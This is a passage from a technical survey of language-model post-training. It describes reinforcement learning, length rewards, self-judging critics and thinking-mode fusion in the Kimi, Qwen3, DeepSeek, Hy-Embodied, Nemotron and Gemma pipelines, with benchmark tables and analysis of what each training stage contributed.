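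ByteDance also combined its rewards differently, mixing preference prompts and checkable prompts in every batch, whereas DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps. ByteDance's reward model was given a reference answer along with the response, which should make it harder to exploit. ByteDance applied a small KL penalty only to the preference prompts. It reports consistent improvement over the four rounds, but the prompts and SFT data also grew, so it is unclear how much each repetition contributed.

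### A clean restart in Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0

Tencent's *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for robots and other physical agents, gives an explicit reason for restarting. Like DeepSeek, Tencent began with a small cold start of a few tens of thousands of checked chains of thought within a larger SFT mix. It then used reinforcement learning to develop the model's reasoning.

The RL model generated four responses to each of a large set of prompts that previously had only direct answers. Tencent checked the final answers and had a language model assess the reasoning. Tencent also favoured prompts whose surviving responses agreed, since agreement makes a lucky guess less likely. About a million examples remained.

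Tencent then fine-tuned the original pre-trained checkpoint on these examples and the remaining direct answers. It argues that continuing from the RL model would have carried over the narrow range of outputs that model had after reinforcement learning. This fits Xiong and colleagues' finding that training on successes alone reduces variety. But the million examples come from the same RL model, so they may pass on some of the narrowness. The direct-answer data and the original checkpoint could restore the variety.

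Tencent found that running the cycle once was sufficient. It then trained two copies of the new model with reinforcement learning and merged their parameters. One copy learned from graded rewards, such as the distance between a predicted point and the correct one, and the other from rewards that mostly marked answers as right or wrong. Tencent trained the copies separately because short outputs work better for precise measurements, while longer reasoning helps with choices and plans.

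The finished model averaged 65.6 on 38 benchmarks, against 61.2 for Qwen3.6-A3B, which has a similar number of active parameters. That comparison tests the whole recipe, including Tencent's robot-specific data, so it is little evidence that the restart itself helped. A direct test would be to fine-tune the RL model and the pre-trained checkpoint on the same million examples, then give both the same final training.

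## Kimi's pipelines from shortened reasoning to training with tools

Moonshot AI published the pipeline for its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 in January 2025, the same month as DeepSeek's R1 preprint. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao et al., 2025) describes ordinary SFT, followed by a small SFT stage on long chains of thought and then reinforcement learning. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot found that accuracy rose as responses grew longer. But it rewarded the model for keeping correct answers short, and looked for ways to transfer its reasoning ability to a model that answers briefly. With K2, K2.5 and K3, Moonshot turned to agents that use tools to work through long tasks.

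### Three stages in k1.5

The first SFT stage used about a million text examples, including 500,000 general questions, 200,000 coding tasks and 200,000 problems in mathematics and science. It also used about a million examples with images. For general questions, annotators wrote a seed set, and a model trained on it generated several answers to each new prompt. Annotators then ranked the answers and improved the best one. For mathematics and code, Moonshot used rejection sampling because automatic checks were more accurate than human judgment.

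The second stage had the same purpose as R1's cold start. Moonshot prompted a model to plan, check its steps, reconsider mistakes and try alternatives, then kept a small set of solutions with verified answers.

To keep models from answering reinforcement learning problems by luck, Moonshot excluded multiple-choice questions and any problem whose answer a model could guess within eight tries without reasoning. To estimate each remaining problem's difficulty, it sampled ten answers from the SFT model. The same mathematical answer can be written in many ways, so Moonshot trained a reward model to reason before deciding whether an answer matched the reference. In spot checks, this model was right 98.5% of the time, compared with 84.4% for one that gave a score directly.

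The old policy writes K responses to each problem x, and training minimises the average of this quantity:

(r(x,yᵢ) − r̄ − τ · ln(π(yᵢ|x) / π_old(yᵢ|x)))²

Here r̄ is the mean reward of the group, and τ sets how strongly the loss keeps the policy near the old one. The loss comes from the same reward formula as DPO, with the old policy as the reference and the mean reward in place of the term containing Z(x). Suppose a quarter of the responses are correct and get a reward of 1, the rest get 0, and τ is 5. A correct response then has a target log-ratio of 0.75/5, or 0.15, which means a probability about 16% higher than under the old policy. A wrong response has a target of −0.05, which means a probability about 5% lower.

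Unlike GRPO, this method does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. The latest policy becomes the new reference at every iteration. Moonshot left out PPO's value network because it would tend to penalise wrong steps even when the model later recovers from them, and the team wanted the model to practise recovering.

Du and colleagues compared their method with ReST, a form of repeated rejection sampling that trains only on the best responses. Their method learned from fewer samples, which agrees with later evidence from Xiong and colleagues that wrong answers are useful in training.

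### The length reward

During reinforcement learning, k1.5's responses grew much longer. To limit this, Moonshot added a length reward that compares each response with the shortest and longest in its group:

λᵢ = 0.5 − (lengthᵢ − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct response receives a length reward of λᵢ, which ranges from 0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong response receives λᵢ when λᵢ is negative and zero otherwise, so short wrong answers earn no length reward. If all the responses are equally long, the length reward is zero.

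Moonshot multiplies this reward by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness. The table shows the results for a group of five responses with two illustrative weights.

| Response | Tokens | Length reward | Total minus group mean, weight 0.2 | Total minus group mean, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Correct | 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Correct | 5,000 | −0.50 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
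| Wrong | 2,000 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Wrong | 4,000 | −0.25 | −0.65 | −0.85 |

Training still favours the longest correct response with the smaller weight, but less strongly, whereas the larger weight makes training discourage a correct solution because it is long.

The length reward also affects groups in which every response is correct. Correctness alone provides no training signal there, so length determines which responses the model learns from. If every response is wrong, the reward favours shorter ones, which could discourage the exploration that a hard problem needs. Moonshot found that the length reward slowed early training, so it introduced the reward only after a period of ordinary reinforcement learning. The signal from failed groups may partly explain the slowdown, since a model fails more often early on.

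### From long reasoning to short answers

Moonshot tried four ways of transferring k1.5's long reasoning to a model that uses fewer tokens:

- **Weight merging.** It averaged the parameters of the long-reasoning model and a short-answer model, with no further training.
- **Shortest rejection sampling.** It sampled eight responses to each question and used the shortest correct one for SFT.
- **DPO.** It treated the shortest correct response as the chosen one. The rejected responses were longer wrong answers and correct answers at least 1.5 times as long.
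- **A second phase of reinforcement learning.** It started from a checkpoint with a good balance of accuracy and length, applied the length reward and sharply reduced the maximum response length.

The second RL phase gave the best accuracy for the number of tokens used. The resulting model scored 60.8% on AIME 2024 with an average of 3,272 tokens per response, while the long-reasoning model scored 77.5%. The gap was much smaller on the easier MATH-500, where they scored 94.6% and 96.2%. A version with even shorter responses scored 88.2% on MATH-500, using about as many tokens as other developers' short-answer models.

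Shortening therefore lowered performance slightly on problems the model could already solve comfortably, and considerably on competition problems. The comparison between methods does not hold compute constant. Weight merging needs no training, while the RL phase gives the model further practice on checkable problems, so some of RL's advantage may come from that practice.

### Synthetic tool use for K2

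K2, released in July 2025, has 1.04 trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them for each token, and answers without extended reasoning. Moonshot used k1.5 and specialised in-house models to write candidate responses for its SFT data, then had models or people judge them. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives most attention to data for tool use, since web text contains few records of an agent completing a task step by step. Moonshot generated such records as follows:

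1. It collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software. Models then invented over 20,000 more, starting from broad areas such as financial trading and robot control.
2. It created thousands of agents by combining different system prompts with different sets of tools.
3. It generated tasks for each agent, along with a rubric that set out the criteria for success, the expected use of tools and points to check along the way.
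4. One model played a user with a particular personality while the agent worked on the task. A simulator returned the results of tool calls and kept track of their effects, so that a booking made in one step would still exist in the next. It also introduced some randomness, including partial failures.
5. A language model judged the finished trajectory against the rubric, and Moonshot kept only those that passed.

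This produced tens of thousands of training examples. *Kimi K2* compares the process to large-scale rejection sampling, with the judge as the filter.

Simulation lets a developer train a model to use tools that would be expensive or risky to run, but the simulator may accept a call that the real software would reject. If the judge accepts it too, the faulty example passes. Moonshot therefore used real sandboxes for programming tasks, running the code and checking the results with unit tests.

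K2 scored 66.1 on Tau2-Bench and 76.5 on ACEBench, two tests of tool use over several turns. *Kimi K2* claims that the model substantially outperformed every other model in the comparison, but it also reports higher scores for Claude Opus 4 on Tau2-Bench (67.6) and GPT-4.1 on ACEBench (80.1). K2 led the open models by a wide margin on Tau2-Bench. ACEBench inspired Moonshot's method for synthesising data, so the training examples probably resembled that test.

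### Joint reinforcement learning and K2's own judgements

After SFT, Moonshot trained K2 with reinforcement learning on many kinds of task together, whereas R1's pipeline had left general preference rewards to the end. The checkable tasks included mathematics, science, logic puzzles, programming and safety prompts. Moonshot used the SFT model's success rate to pick problems of moderate difficulty. For software engineering, it built tasks from GitHub issues and code changes, with unit tests to check the fixes. It ran these tasks on a system that could handle over 10,000 sandboxes at once.

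Moonshot used code to verify that responses met length limits, but needed a language model to judge whether they followed subtler instructions. It added another check for responses that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction. It also trained a separate judge to find sentences that made factual claims unsupported by the preceding text.

Creative writing and open-ended questions have no correct answer, so Moonshot had K2 judge its own responses. K2 writes several responses to a prompt, then acts as a critic and compares them in pairs using rubrics. The resulting ranking determines the reward. The core rubrics describe the values Moonshot wants in its assistant, others are meant to prevent reward hacking, and annotators write others for particular kinds of request. The critic can weigh most rubrics against its own judgement, but Moonshot can make some mandatory. To prepare K2 for this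 role, Moonshot had included preference data in its SFT.

A model that judges its own responses could come to reward its own mistakes. Moonshot tries to prevent this by continually training the critic on K2's latest responses to checkable prompts. For example, if a checker finds that only one of two solutions is correct, the critic can learn to rank that solution higher. Moonshot expects this training to improve the critic's judgement on tasks without a checker. Using the latest responses also helps keep the critic from becoming outdated as K2 changes, a problem that led Meta to collect new comparisons for every version of Llama 2-Chat.

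The transfer is most plausible where a good answer depends on sound reasoning or accurate facts. Unit tests can't measure whether a story is moving or a reply is tactful. For those qualities, the critic still relies on its preference data and the rubrics, and a bias in either could persist even if the critic judges mathematics well.

### A token budget and an auxiliary loss

For K2, Moonshot replaced k1.5's relative length reward with a fixed token budget for each type of task. It cut off and penalized responses that exceeded the budget. The relative reward had favored shorter responses within a group even when all of them were brief, while the budget gave no reward for shortening a response that already fit.

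Moonshot also added an auxiliary loss to the RL objective to limit forgetting:

total loss = RL loss + weight × SFT loss on selected examples

The team chose these examples by hand for their quality. OpenAI had used the same idea for InstructGPT, but with ordinary pre-training text. Moonshot used it to preserve what K2 had learned from good data and to keep the model from overfitting to the tasks in the RL stage. Moonshot also lowered the sampling temperature over the course of training, so that K2 tried varied approaches early and gave more reliable answers later.

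### Images and shorter reasoning in K2.5

K2.5 added images and video. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot continued pre-training from a late K2 checkpoint on about 15 trillion tokens of text and visual data. For SFT, Moonshot generated candidate responses with K2, its reasoning version, K2 Thinking, and in-house specialist models. The SFT data contained only text, an approach the paper calls zero-vision SFT. The model learned to handle images by writing Python code, for instance to separate an object from its background and count the pixels.

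In preliminary experiments, SFT on both text and visual examples gave much worse results on visual agent tasks than SFT on text alone. Moonshot suspects it lacked good enough visual data. Hand-designed visual examples tend to cover only a few simple operations, such as cropping and rotating, while text examples cover many ways of solving a problem with code.

The text-only model sometimes ignored images. Moonshot corrected this with reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks that require looking at them, such as locating objects, reading charts and solving scientific problems that depend on diagrams. Moonshot could use the successful responses as SFT data for later training. It then grouped its RL tasks by ability, such as coding or reasoning, and combined text and images within each group.

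Moonshot also changed the RL objective. Training and response generation run on different software, which can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when the weights are identical, and these differences accumulate over long tasks. K2.5's objective ignores a token's reward signal when the token's probability under the current policy differs too much from its probability under the old one. PPO keeps the signal if it would bring the two probabilities closer, but K2.5's objective drops it regardless. *Kimi K2.5* calls this essential for stable training on long tool-use tasks.

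Models trained under fixed token budgets often failed to benefit when given more tokens. To solve this, K2.5 was trained with Toggle, a method that alternates between two phases. In one phase, a correct response earns its reward only if it fits a token budget. This budget applies only to problems the model already solves often enough. In the other phase, the model can use the full length allowed.

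Each problem's budget is a chosen percentile of the lengths of its correct responses, measured at the start of training. Suppose the budget is 8,000 tokens, the accuracy threshold is 50%, and the model solves the problem 75% of the time. A correct response of 10,000 tokens earns no reward in the limited phase and full reward in the other phase. If the model solved the problem only 25% of the time, which is below the threshold, the same response would earn full reward in both phases.

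When Moonshot tested Toggle on K2 Thinking, output became 25–30% shorter on average with almost no loss of accuracy. Much of the reduction came from fewer repeated checks and mechanical calculations. When Moonshot applied Toggle only to mathematics and programming, responses to science and general knowledge questions also became shorter. The comparison starts from one model and changes one part of its training, so it is good evidence for Toggle's effect.

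K2.5 also scored higher than K2 Thinking while using fewer tokens on most reasoning tests, though many other things had changed between the two models. The table gives accuracy, with average output tokens in brackets.

| Benchmark | K2 Thinking | K2.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 94.5 (30,000) | 96.1 (25,000) | 95.0 (15,000) |
| HMMT February 2025 | 89.4 (35,000) | 95.4 (27,000) | 97.3 (16,000) |
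| LiveCodeBench | 82.6 (25,000) | 85.0 (18,000) | 87.4 (13,000) |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.5 (13,000) | 87.6 (14,000) | 91.9 (8,000) |

K2.5 still used considerably more tokens than Google's model on all four. Developers split text into tokens differently, so the counts are only roughly comparable across companies.

### Training a model to divide its work

An agent that works alone must take its steps one after another and fit everything it finds into one context. Moonshot trained K2.5 to act as an orchestrator that can create subagents and give them parts of a task to do in parallel. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and used frozen copies of earlier checkpoints as the subagents, because one can't tell from a wrong final answer which agent made the mistake, and training all of them together was likely to be unstable.

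The reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ · (creating subagents) + λ₂ · (subtasks finished) + task result

The first part counters the orchestrator's tendency to do everything itself. On its own, this part would encourage the model to create subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewards finished subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduces both weights to zero, so by the end only the task result affects the reward.

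Moonshot limits the length of a task in critical steps. These are the orchestrator's steps plus, for each stage, the steps of the slowest subagent. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to create three subagents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps, and then one step to write the answer. The count is 1 + 30 + 1, or 32. If the orchestrator divided the same work into parts of 17, 17 and 18 steps, the count would be 20. Creating more subagents lowers the count only if it shortens the longest part.

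On WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts from the web, K2.5 scored 72.7 alone and 79.0 with subagents. Subagents also made such tasks run up to 4.5 times faster. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, they raised the score from 60.6 to 78.4. But a single agent reached 74.9 when it could clear old material from its context, so most of the improvement did not require subagents.

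These scores compare two ways of running K2.5 and show that parallel work helps, but part of the benefit may come from the extra computation and context that subagents provide. To measure the effect of the training, Moonshot would need to give the same subagents to a K2.5 checkpoint from before this stage.

### Million-token tasks in K3

*Kimi K3* (2026) introduces a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion active per token, and a context window of a million tokens. Moonshot trained it with reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. According to Kimi's launch announcement, maximum effort was the default, and later updates would add low and high settings.

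Moonshot also extended reinforcement learning to agent tasks of up to a million tokens. For K2, it had already paused very long responses and resumed them in the next training iteration. K3's training system saves the state of the sandbox along with the unfinished response, so an agent working on a software project, for example, still has the files it edited when it resumes.

*Kimi K3* credits the model's reinforcement learning with robust performance on long tasks and the ability to combine skills in new ways. Overall, K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but beat the other models Moonshot tested. K3 had a new architecture and better training data, which together made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as for K2. Any advantage over K2.5 therefore comes from much more than the change in post-training.

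### Tracing K2.5's gains to a stage

Moonshot measured K2.5 on text benchmarks immediately before and after visual reinforcement learning. The table places those scores between K2's and the finished model's.

| Benchmark | K2 | K2.5 before visual RL | K2.5 after visual RL | Finished K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 81.1 | 84.7 | 86.4 | 87.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.1 | 84.3 | 86.4 | 87.6 |
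| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 49.1 | 56.7 | 58.9 | 61.0 |

Training on images made the model slightly better on text benchmarks. The gain on GPQA Diamond is only about four of its 198 questions, but MMLU-Pro has around 12,000, so the 1.7-point gain there is unlikely to be due to chance. Moonshot suggests that visual tasks made the model more certain on questions that involve extracting structured information. But the visual training also included scientific problems, and practice in scientific reasoning could help on these tests whether or not the problems include images. Running the same amount of reinforcement learning on text alone would help separate the two explanations.

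Most of the improvement over K2 came before visual RL. By then, K2.5 had been pre-trained on trillions more tokens than K2 and fine-tuned on SFT data from a reasoning model. Moonshot had also tested K2 without extended reasoning and limited most of its answers to 8,192 tokens, so that part of the gain cannot be attributed to any single stage.

There is less evidence for K2's own stages. *Kimi K2* reports that the synthetic tool data significantly improved tool use and that the auxiliary loss substantially improved generalisation, but it does not compare scores with and without either one, or with and without the self-judged rewards. K2 ranked first among open models on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard in July 2025, based on more than 3,000 user votes. This ranking supports Moonshot's recipe as a whole, but it does not show whether the critic or the SFT data improved the responses.

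## Combining thinking and direct answers in one model

A reasoning model such as R1 may write thousands of tokens before it answers, which is slow and expensive for a simple request such as finding a synonym. A model trained on short answers responds at once but does much worse on hard problems. A developer can offer one of each, as Moonshot did with K2 and K2 Thinking, but then has to train and host two models, and someone has to choose between them for each request. Several developers have therefore trained a single model with a thinking mode, in which it writes a chain of thought before answering, and a non-thinking mode, in which it answers directly.

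The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes one way to combine a thinking mode and a direct-answer mode in one model. Alibaba released the Qwen3 models in April 2025 in eight sizes, from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scores very differently in the two modes on some tasks and almost the same on others.

| Benchmark | Thinking | Non-thinking |
|---|---|---|
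| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 85.7 | 40.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 70.7 | 35.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.1 | 62.9 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| ArenaHard (preference) | 95.6 | 96.1 |
| RULER (retrieval from long texts) | 92.2 | 95.0 |

Thinking doubled the scores in competition mathematics and programming. It made almost no difference to instruction following and made the model slightly worse at retrieving information from long texts. A switch for turning thinking on or off therefore saves a lot of computation with little loss of quality, provided the user or developer knows which kind of request is coming.

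### Cold start and reasoning RL in Qwen3

Qwen trained its 32B and 235B models in four stages and distilled both modes from them into its smaller models. The first stage was a cold start like R1's, on problems in mathematics, code, logic and science with known answers or tests. Qwen used an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to remove questions that were hard to check and questions that model could answer correctly without a chain of thought.

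Qwen then used QwQ-32B, its earlier reasoning model, to generate several solutions to each remaining problem, and annotators checked the problems it repeatedly failed to solve. Qwen dropped solutions with wrong answers, heavy repetition, signs of guessing, mixed languages or a summary that contradicted the reasoning. It used few examples and few training steps at this stage because it wanted to teach a pattern of reasoning and leave the improvement in accuracy to reinforcement learning.

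The second stage used GRPO on 3,995 problems, compared with about 80,000 prompts for reasoning in R1's pipeline. Qwen chose problems that were new to the model and as hard as possible while still learnable. It drew many responses to each problem and kept the policy's randomness steady or slowly rising. Over 170 steps, the 235B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1%. The run could be short partly because the model had already learned from QwQ-32B's solutions.

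### Fusing the modes

In the third stage, which it calls thinking mode fusion, Qwen used SFT to teach the model to give direct answers as well. Qwen started this stage from the RL checkpoint, so it had to avoid overwriting the reasoning the model had just learned. DeepSeek had instead gone back to the base model at the equivalent point in R1's pipeline.

It did this by having the RL model write the thinking examples itself. The model solved the cold-start problems again, and Qwen kept solutions that passed rejection sampling. These examples penalise the new model for no longer writing the solutions that the RL model wrote. At first they change very little. If Qwen had kept every sample, their average effect on the weights would initially be zero, because for any policy π:

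average of ∇ ln π(y|x) over responses y drawn from π = 0

Filtering also pushes the model towards correct solutions. As training on the direct answers in the mix changes the model's weights, training on the thinking examples begins to counteract those changes.

The non-thinking examples covered a much wider range of tasks, including creative writing, role-play, translation and question answering as well as code and mathematics. Qwen assessed their quality with automatically generated checklists and raised the share of translation examples to improve performance in less common languages.

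A user can choose the mode by typing "/think" or "/no_think" in a message, and a developer can put either flag in the system prompt. Thinking is the default, so some of the training examples with thinking had no flag. In longer conversations, Qwen inserted flags at random and trained the model to obey the most recent one.

A direct response still contains an empty reasoning block, which keeps the format the same in both modes. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), turning thinking off in Qwen3's chat template places this empty block at the start of the response before the model writes anything. This gives developers firmer control than the flag, which the model might fail to follow in the middle of a conversation, because the answer always came after an empty block in the model's training examples.

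The fourth stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions, obeying the mode flags, using tools and answering from retrieved documents. The Qwen team scored responses with rules where it could. For other tasks, it used either Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which compared the response with a reference answer, or a reward model trained on human preferences.

### What each stage changed

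Qwen tested the 32B model after the second, third and fourth stages. The internal benchmarks CounterFactQA, LengthCtrl and ToolUse test whether the model notices a false premise, keeps to a requested length and calls tools correctly.

| Benchmark | Thinking, after reasoning RL | Thinking, after fusion | Thinking, after general RL | Non-thinking, after fusion | Non-thinking, after general RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
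| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 50.4 | 54.6 |
| MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 85.7 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| ArenaHard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 92.8 |
| CounterFactQA | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
| LengthCtrl | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 | 84.9 | 87.3 |
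| ToolUse | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 | 73.2 | 86.5 |

Fusion lowered the thinking mode's score by 1.9 points on AIME and 1.2 on LiveCodeBench. Qwen averaged 64 attempts at each of AIME's 30 problems, so sampling noise should change the difference between two scores by no more than about 1.2 points. The AIME drop after fusion could be partly noise, but the total AIME drop of 2.4 points over both stages is harder to dismiss, especially as LiveCodeBench also fell after each stage.

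It is less clear that combining the modes caused the loss. General RL lowered the LiveCodeBench score by another 1.5 points, more than fusion had. The Qwen Team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised ability on hard problems, and it accepted this to make the model more versatile. If so, a model with only a thinking mode would also lose some accuracy once its developer trained it on broader tasks such as writing letters and calling tools.

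Fusion also improved the thinking mode on general tasks, by 10.9 points on CounterFactQA and 8.0 on LengthCtrl, even though the thinking examples came from the cold-start problems, which excluded requests for general writing. The model probably learned to keep to a requested length from the direct answers and applied this in both modes. A separate thinking model would have to learn it from other data.

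The last stage, general RL, made the model better at switching between thinking and direct answers. In conversations with flags inserted at random, its score for using the right mode rose from 88.7 after fusion to 98.9 after general RL.

### Thinking budgets

Turning thinking on or off doesn't suit the many requests that need some reasoning but not 30,000 tokens of it. Qwen3 therefore also accepts a thinking budget, which limits the length of the chain of thought. When the reasoning reaches the limit, the software stops it and inserts a sentence saying that time is short and the solution must be given now, followed by the marker that closes the reasoning block. The model then answers from its reasoning so far.

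Qwen did not train the model on interrupted reasoning and attributes its ability to answer when reasoning is cut off to fusion. This is plausible because the model has learned to answer after both a full chain of thought and an empty one, and an unfinished chain lies between the two. A model trained only on finished reasoning has always had a conclusion to copy into its answer. But Qwen did not publish results for the earlier RL checkpoint under the same interruption, so that checkpoint may have had the ability too.

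*Mid-Think* (2026) also finds that particular tokens can make a hybrid model reason at an intermediate length, though nobody had trained it to do so. The paper reports that training Qwen3-8B with GRPO took far less time in the intermediate and non-thinking modes than in thinking mode, where the model wrote very long responses.

In Qwen's tests of the 235B model, scores in mathematics, coding and science rose smoothly as the thinking budget grew. Gains can be much less steady on other tasks. *Sanzaru* (2026) tests how well teams of models cooperate when each has different information, and includes 216 episodes for each thinking setting of Qwen-3.8-Flash, a later model. The teams succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with a cap of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap. Capped thinking gave about a quarter of the gain from uncapped thinking. Compared with thinking off, it reduced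 timeouts from 75 to 41 but increased wrong actions from 97 to 109.

Small models sometimes need a reasoning budget. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the thinking variants of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B often failed to close the reasoning block. Without a limit, they filled the context with reasoning and scored near zero, so the evaluators imposed a budget of 32,000 tokens. The evaluators suspect that the smallest models had too little reinforcement learning on their own outputs, since larger models in the same families stopped much more reliably.

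Nvidia directly trained *Nemotron 3 Ultra* to answer when software cuts its reasoning short. It took examples with full reasoning, cut the reasoning at random lengths and left the final answer unchanged. If the original reasoning had 12,000 tokens and the random budget was 3,000, the training example would contain the first 3,000 tokens, the closing marker and the original answer. Nvidia left the closing marker out of the loss for these examples so that the model wouldn't learn to end its own reasoning at arbitrary points.

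A possible drawback is that training may reward the model for stating a conclusion that its visible reasoning doesn't support, because the answer in the example depends on 9,000 tokens that are no longer in the model's context. The model can fill in the missing steps on an easy problem, but on a hard one it may learn to guess confidently.

### Other ways to build the switch

Nvidia had used a simpler control for its Llama-Nemotron models in early 2025. The system prompt contains either "detailed thinking on" or "detailed thinking off". To teach the difference, Nvidia included prompts in its SFT data that each had both a reasoned response and a direct one, so that the model could not infer the right mode from the prompt's topic. Qwen's two sets of examples overlapped in subject but were not paired in this way.

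In August 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.1, which combined the roles of its earlier models R1 (reasoning) and V3 (direct answers). The chat template selects the mode, as in Qwen3.

Nemotron 3 Ultra has a medium-effort mode as well as full reasoning. Nvidia first trained this mode with SFT on responses that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B generated at its own medium setting for mathematics, science and instruction-following prompts, then refined it with reinforcement learning. A model trained for medium effort can plan a shorter solution from the start, whereas a budget cuts off its reasoning when the limit is reached.

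DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) takes this further, with three modes called Non-think, Think High and Think Max. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for the different levels of effort, each with its own length penalty and context window during reinforcement learning, and later merged them with its other specialists into one model. In Non-think mode, the response starts with the marker that closes the reasoning block, so the answer follows immediately. Think Max adds a system instruction to consider every alternative and write out each step.

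DeepSeek gives no formula for the length penalty, but a simple example shows how its size can affect how long a model reasons. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and another 20,000 tokens of reasoning would raise the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 70%, an average gain of 0.1 points. A penalty of 0.01 points per 1,000 tokens would subtract 0.2 points for the extra reasoning, so training would teach the model to stop. If the penalty were 0.002, the extra reasoning would lose only 0.04 points, and training would teach the model to continue.

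The table gives scores for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models.

| Benchmark | Non-think | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT February 2026 (mathematics) | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| Apex (very hard mathematics) | 0.4 | 27.4 | 38.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (factual recall) | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |
| SWE Verified (fixing software bugs) | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 |
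| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 59.1 | 63.3 | 67.9 |
| MCPAtlas (tool use) | 69.4 | 74.2 | 73.6 |

High effort gives most of the benefit on ordinary competition problems, while Max effort adds 10.9 points on the much harder Apex. Max effort also helps considerably with factual recall, where High barely helps. Without thinking, the model scores within 7 points of its best on software bugs. Some of the difference between High and Max in mathematics may come from the prompts, because DeepSeek asked for a rigorous proof only in Max mode. DeepSeek also allowed 8,000 tokens of context for Non-think, 128,000 for High and 384,000 for Max.

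One comparison suggests that non-thinking scores depend on more than ability. In Non-think mode, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 40.8 on HMMT, 9.1 points above Pro, despite having less than a fifth of Pro's parameters. With thinking on, Pro scored slightly higher. DeepSeek's mathematics prompts asked the model to reason step by step, so even a "direct" response could include some working, and Flash may have written more of it.

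### Qwen's separate models

In July 2025, three months after releasing Qwen3, Qwen replaced the 235B hybrid with two models, Instruct for direct answers and Thinking for reasoning. The cloud provider Nebius (2025) quotes the Qwen team's explanation that, after talking to its users, it decided to stop using the hybrid mode and train the two separately "so we can get the best quality possible".

The change affected several models. Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, noted that Qwen released separate thinking and non-thinking 30B models on consecutive days, and he called the policy a reversal. The new 4B thinking model also had no switch between modes, and the default template for the later Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking forces it to think, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

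The 235B thinking model scored higher than the hybrid had in thinking mode:

| Benchmark | Hybrid, April 2025 | Thinking only, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 71.1 | 81.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 82.8 | 84.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 92.7 | 93.8 |

These gains are weak evidence against hybrids, because Qwen changed many other things at the same time. In its model card, Qwen credits three months of further work on the quality and depth of the model's reasoning, and warns that the new version thinks for longer. Qwen also says the new model handles 262,144 tokens natively. It had pre-trained the original on sequences of up to 32,768 tokens and relied on extrapolation for longer ones.

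The stage scores for Qwen3-32B make it unlikely that separation accounts for most of the improvement. Its GPQA score rose by 0.2 points after fusion and fell by 0.6 after general RL. If the 235B model behaved similarly, undoing both stages would account for only about 0.4 of the 10 points that Qwen gained. The 235B model may have lost nothing in mathematics. It scored 85.1% on AIME 2024 after reasoning RL and 85.7% as the finished hybrid, although Qwen may have used different settings for the earlier test.

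Separating the modes could still help in ways these scores don't measure. A developer with a dedicated thinking model can run reinforcement learning for longer without checking at each step that direct answers haven't gotten worse, and can choose data and rewards for one kind of response. Part of the July gain may have come from this. There is even less evidence about whether combining the modes makes direct answers worse, because Qwen3's non-thinking mode did not exist before fusion, so it has no earlier score to compare. To measure the effect on both modes, Qwen would have to compare a hybrid with two single-mode models trained using the same total data and compute.

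Qwen later brought back the switch between thinking and direct answers. Experiments in *Sanzaru* show that Qwen-3.8-Flash can run with thinking off, capped or unlimited. The Mellum2 evaluation mentions a thinking variant of Qwen3.5-4B, which could be a separate model or a mode. DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra also combine levels of effort in one model, so by 2026 at least three developers had judged any loss of accuracy worth accepting.

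## Teacher distillation and averaged reward models in Gemma

Google builds its Gemma models to run on phones, laptops and single graphics cards, and trains them with help from much larger models, as Alibaba did with its smaller Qwen3 models. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) covers four sizes from 1 to 27 billion. Both pipelines combine distillation from a teacher model, reinforcement learning and weight averaging, but the rewards changed considerably from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3.

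| | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | A larger model | A large instruction-tuned model |
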